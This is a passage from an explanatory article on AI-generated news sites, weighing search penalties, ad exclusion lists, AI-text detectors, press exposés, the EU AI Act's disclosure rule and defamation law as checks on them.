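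Enforcement has been patchy. 404 Media found Google News promoting apparently AI-generated articles years before the Brown Brothers case. Manach told Press Gazette that Discover had recommended entirely false AI stories, including one about the end of banknotes in France. He called Discover a "cash machine" for site owners, some of whom hope to earn thousands of dollars a day.

When Harrison Dupré and Christian first contacted Google about Brown Brothers Media, it gave them a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. About two weeks after publication, the sites had disappeared from Google News, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), which recounts Futurism's reporting. Even a search for a site's exact name returned only its social media accounts, other outlets' mentions of it, or unrelated organisations.

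This is the best evidence that a ranking penalty can hurt an automated network, but the network stopped publishing and disappeared from Google at nearly the same time, so outsiders cannot tell which caused which. The company may have stopped because it had lost its traffic or because of the publicity.

A Google penalty hurts some operators much more than others. Someone who loses a $366 site can buy another the same afternoon, while Brown Brothers Media had paid six figures for Silicon Canals alone. Google's rule also targets mass production and unoriginal pages, so a site that carefully checked 50 rewrites a day could still break it. Publishing less would therefore protect an operator better than adding more checks.

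### Advertising exclusion lists

Most adverts on these sites come from automatic auctions. When a reader opens a page, software offers the empty space to advertisers, whose own software bids within a fraction of a second. Advertisers can give their bidding software an exclusion list of sites to skip. NewsGuard sells its list of AI content farms for this purpose through advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk.

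Brands do seem to need help avoiding such sites. NewsGuard once found 141 well-known companies advertising on them within two months, and most presumably didn't know. But NewsGuard hasn't reported how much money the sites have lost because of the exclusions, so the effect of the exclusions is unknown.

A list works only if the advertiser uses it and knows where its adverts are going. An older ProPublica investigation found that about one million publishers in Google's advertising network could stay anonymous to buyers. Brands can't exclude the sites of publishers that do. Even when a brand excludes a site, other buyers may take the space at a lower price.

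Lower ad prices could also worsen standards at sites that stay in business. Suppose exclusion cuts a site's rate from the American $23.30 per thousand impressions to 83 cents. An unchecked article that costs 2 cents then needs 24 impressions to break even instead of one, which is still easy to reach. An article with the cheaper check needs 7,700 instead of 270. A site that checks its work would therefore suffer far more than a content farm if the list wrongly included it.

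### Detectors and the people who check them

NewsGuard's system uses Pangram's detector to scan far more pages than any person could read. Analysts then review the results and can catch the detector's mistakes, such as flagging a small-town paper with a stiff house style.

NewsGuard hasn't published an error rate for the combined system, but a rough calculation shows why the analysts matter. The company has data on more than 35,000 news and information sources. Suppose people write 32,000 of them and the detector wrongly flags 1% of those, close to the share of .com pages from early 2021, before ChatGPT, that the same detector flagged in Pew's analysis. Without the analysts, the list would include 320 human-written sites and about 3,000 content farms, so nearly one flag in ten would be wrong. At Pangram's advertised accuracy of 99.98%, only about six human-written sites would be flagged.

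A site needs many AI-written articles to qualify, so scattered detector errors mostly wouldn't matter, but errors concentrated on one site could get it wrongly classified. Researchers have found that some earlier detectors mistook essays by people writing in a second language for AI writing, and a similar weakness could affect a whole immigrant newspaper.

Human review doesn't catch the sites that the software misses, because the analysts see only the ones it flags. An operator can avoid review by rewriting the text until the detector passes it. This may be one reason Manach's list, which he compiles without detectors, is so much longer.

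Even a perfect detector of AI writing wouldn't show whether an article is accurate. Pangram could correctly identify every AI-written sentence in both a carefully checked article and a fabricated one. An honest automated publication can stay off NewsGuard's list by disclosing its use of AI, but it gets no credit there for accuracy.

### Exposure by reporters

Press investigations have the clearest record of making operators act. Brown Brothers Media was not the only operator to respond to press coverage. The South Florida Standard went offline, Nota closed its local sites, and Acutus stopped publishing new stories. Earlier, in 2023, *Sports Illustrated* removed articles supplied by AdVon after Futurism reported on their fake authors. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the magazine's publisher, The Arena Group, said AdVon had assured it that humans wrote the articles, but that AdVon had used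 pen names "to protect author privacy". The magazine ended the partnership despite AdVon's assurance.

These are all cases that reporters chose to publish, and a failed exposé attracts little attention, so the success rate is probably lower than it looks. The method is also slow. Futurism's investigation took months and ran to more than 7,500 words, while NewsGuard was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month.

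The subject of an investigation may also be able to get it removed from search results. Under American copyright law, a person can send a search engine a notice claiming that a page copies their work. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) explains that the search engine typically removes the page first, and the publisher then has to go through a slow process to restore it. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google removed a story about a company called Clickout Media after one such claim, the second Press Gazette story to disappear this way. Operators who depend on Google for readers have a strong reason to want critical reporting removed from its results.

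### Operators who don't need advertising

NewsGuard links 358 imitation local newspapers, about one in eight of the sites on its March list, to the Russian operation Storm-1516. Whoever pays for them wants influence, so cutting off their advertising would remove a little income at most. Exposure also hurts their operator less than it would a publisher with a reputation to protect, because the operator can run the same software under a new name and web address.

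Platforms still have some power over these sites, because a false story on a page that looks like a local paper has little effect if social networks limit its spread. Plagiarism Today doubts that fake AI news sites have much effect on public opinion at present. It argues that making one more convincing takes extra human work for diminishing returns, and that AI images and videos on social media have been more persuasive. That may be true of a site nobody visits, but the argument is weaker for a story that larger accounts pick up, as happened with CitizenWatchReport's claim about the senators' hotels.

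For such an operator, editorial standards aren't an expense to weigh against income, because accuracy would defeat the purpose.

### The European disclosure rule

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The rule doesn't apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has gone through human review or editorial control.

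Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including a separate requirement in the same article that makers of AI systems put machine-readable marks in their output. The Act can apply to operators outside Europe if people in the EU use the output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

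The Commission also brought experts together to write a voluntary code of practice on labelling. In the first draft, from December 2025, they proposed a common icon for AI content and asked publishers who rely on the exemption to record who took editorial responsibility, when they approved the text and what review process they used.

RuntimeWire's software publishes about eight stories a day before Merket reads them. If the rule covers those stories, European readers should see a label on them. The stories he reads before publication don't need one, even though the same agents wrote both kinds.

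There is a good case for the rule because a regulator doesn't have to prove that a story is false, which can take weeks. It only has to show that AI wrote the story, that no label appeared and that nobody reviewed it. An outlet with an invented newsroom would have trouble naming a reviewer. The rule also removes some of the advantage that secretive sites have over open ones such as The Dissent. The records described in the draft code would let an inspector calculate how many stories a reviewer approved per working hour.

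The argument against the exemption is that it rewards token review. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must check. A one-minute approval by someone earning $20 an hour costs 33 cents. If a story earns $8.25 from 10,000 ad impressions, a label that puts off one reader in ten costs 83 cents. The operator would therefore save money by paying for the approval instead of showing the label, and neither choice requires the $6.30 fact-check.

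The law also favors careless human review over careful automated checking. A site that spends $35 per article on automated checks has to label its articles, while a site whose employee clicks "approve" without opening a source can claim an exemption. Silicon Canals' October policy, which combines AI drafts with human approval, closely matches the wording of that exemption. Whether the approval is a real check depends on how long reviewers spend on each article, which Silicon Canals could show by publishing the number of articles each named editor approves per day.

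The objection about token reviews seems stronger if the aim is accuracy, since neither a label nor a quick approval corrects a false story. The rule is more useful for finding out who is responsible, but even there its reach is limited. A regulator can't fine an operator it can't identify, and much of what content farms publish, such as celebrity gossip and lifestyle advice, may not count as a matter of public interest.

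### Defamation and American law

Someone falsely accused by an automated publication can sue its operator for defamation. The operator can't simply blame the model, because the operator chose to publish the output. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post, but a story written by the site's own software is hard to describe as someone else's post. Courts have not yet settled how the law applies to AI text.

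In American defamation law, the hard part is proving fault. A public official has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The San Mateo district attorney would face this test if he sued Hoodline, and an operator who never read the story could say that nobody there knew it was false. Failing to investigate usually isn't enough to prove recklessness, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. Private individuals generally have to prove only negligence.

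The law could discourage operators from checking stories. If a fact-checking agent flags an accusation as unsupported and the operator publishes it anyway, the stored warning is evidence of recklessness. An operator with no checker leaves no such record. Acutus' database recorded 42 stories that its own reviewer had marked as needing revision. An operator who does install a checker is safer obeying it, which is a rare case of the law giving operators a reason to heed a publication gate.

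Canadian law gives operators a better reason to check their stories. If William Azaroff, whom Surrey Speak falsely reported as resigning over racist tweets, sued for defamation, he wouldn't have to prove fault. The publisher would have to defend itself, for instance by showing that the story was in the public interest and that it had tried diligently to verify the facts. Good logs would help with that defence, but the publisher would have very little to support it if nobody had read the story before publication.

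Few cases have tested any of this on an automated newsroom. The closest is in Ireland, where the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN Breaking, a site that relied heavily on AI. BNN had put his photograph on a story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct, and Microsoft's MSN portal had promoted it. In the United States, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A site that presents itself as a newspaper would find both arguments harder to make.

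State AI laws barely cover written news. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The FAIR News Act, a New York bill introduced in early 2026, proposed requiring labels on news that AI had substantially written and human review of AI-generated material before publication. Any such law would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because courts are wary of letting the government tell newspapers what to print or how to edit.

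Defamation law also misses the most common kind of fabrication, which is inventing a source. "Sarah Chen" of the Electronic Frontier Foundation doesn't exist, so she has no reputation to damage, and the EFF could sue only if her invented words had harmed it.
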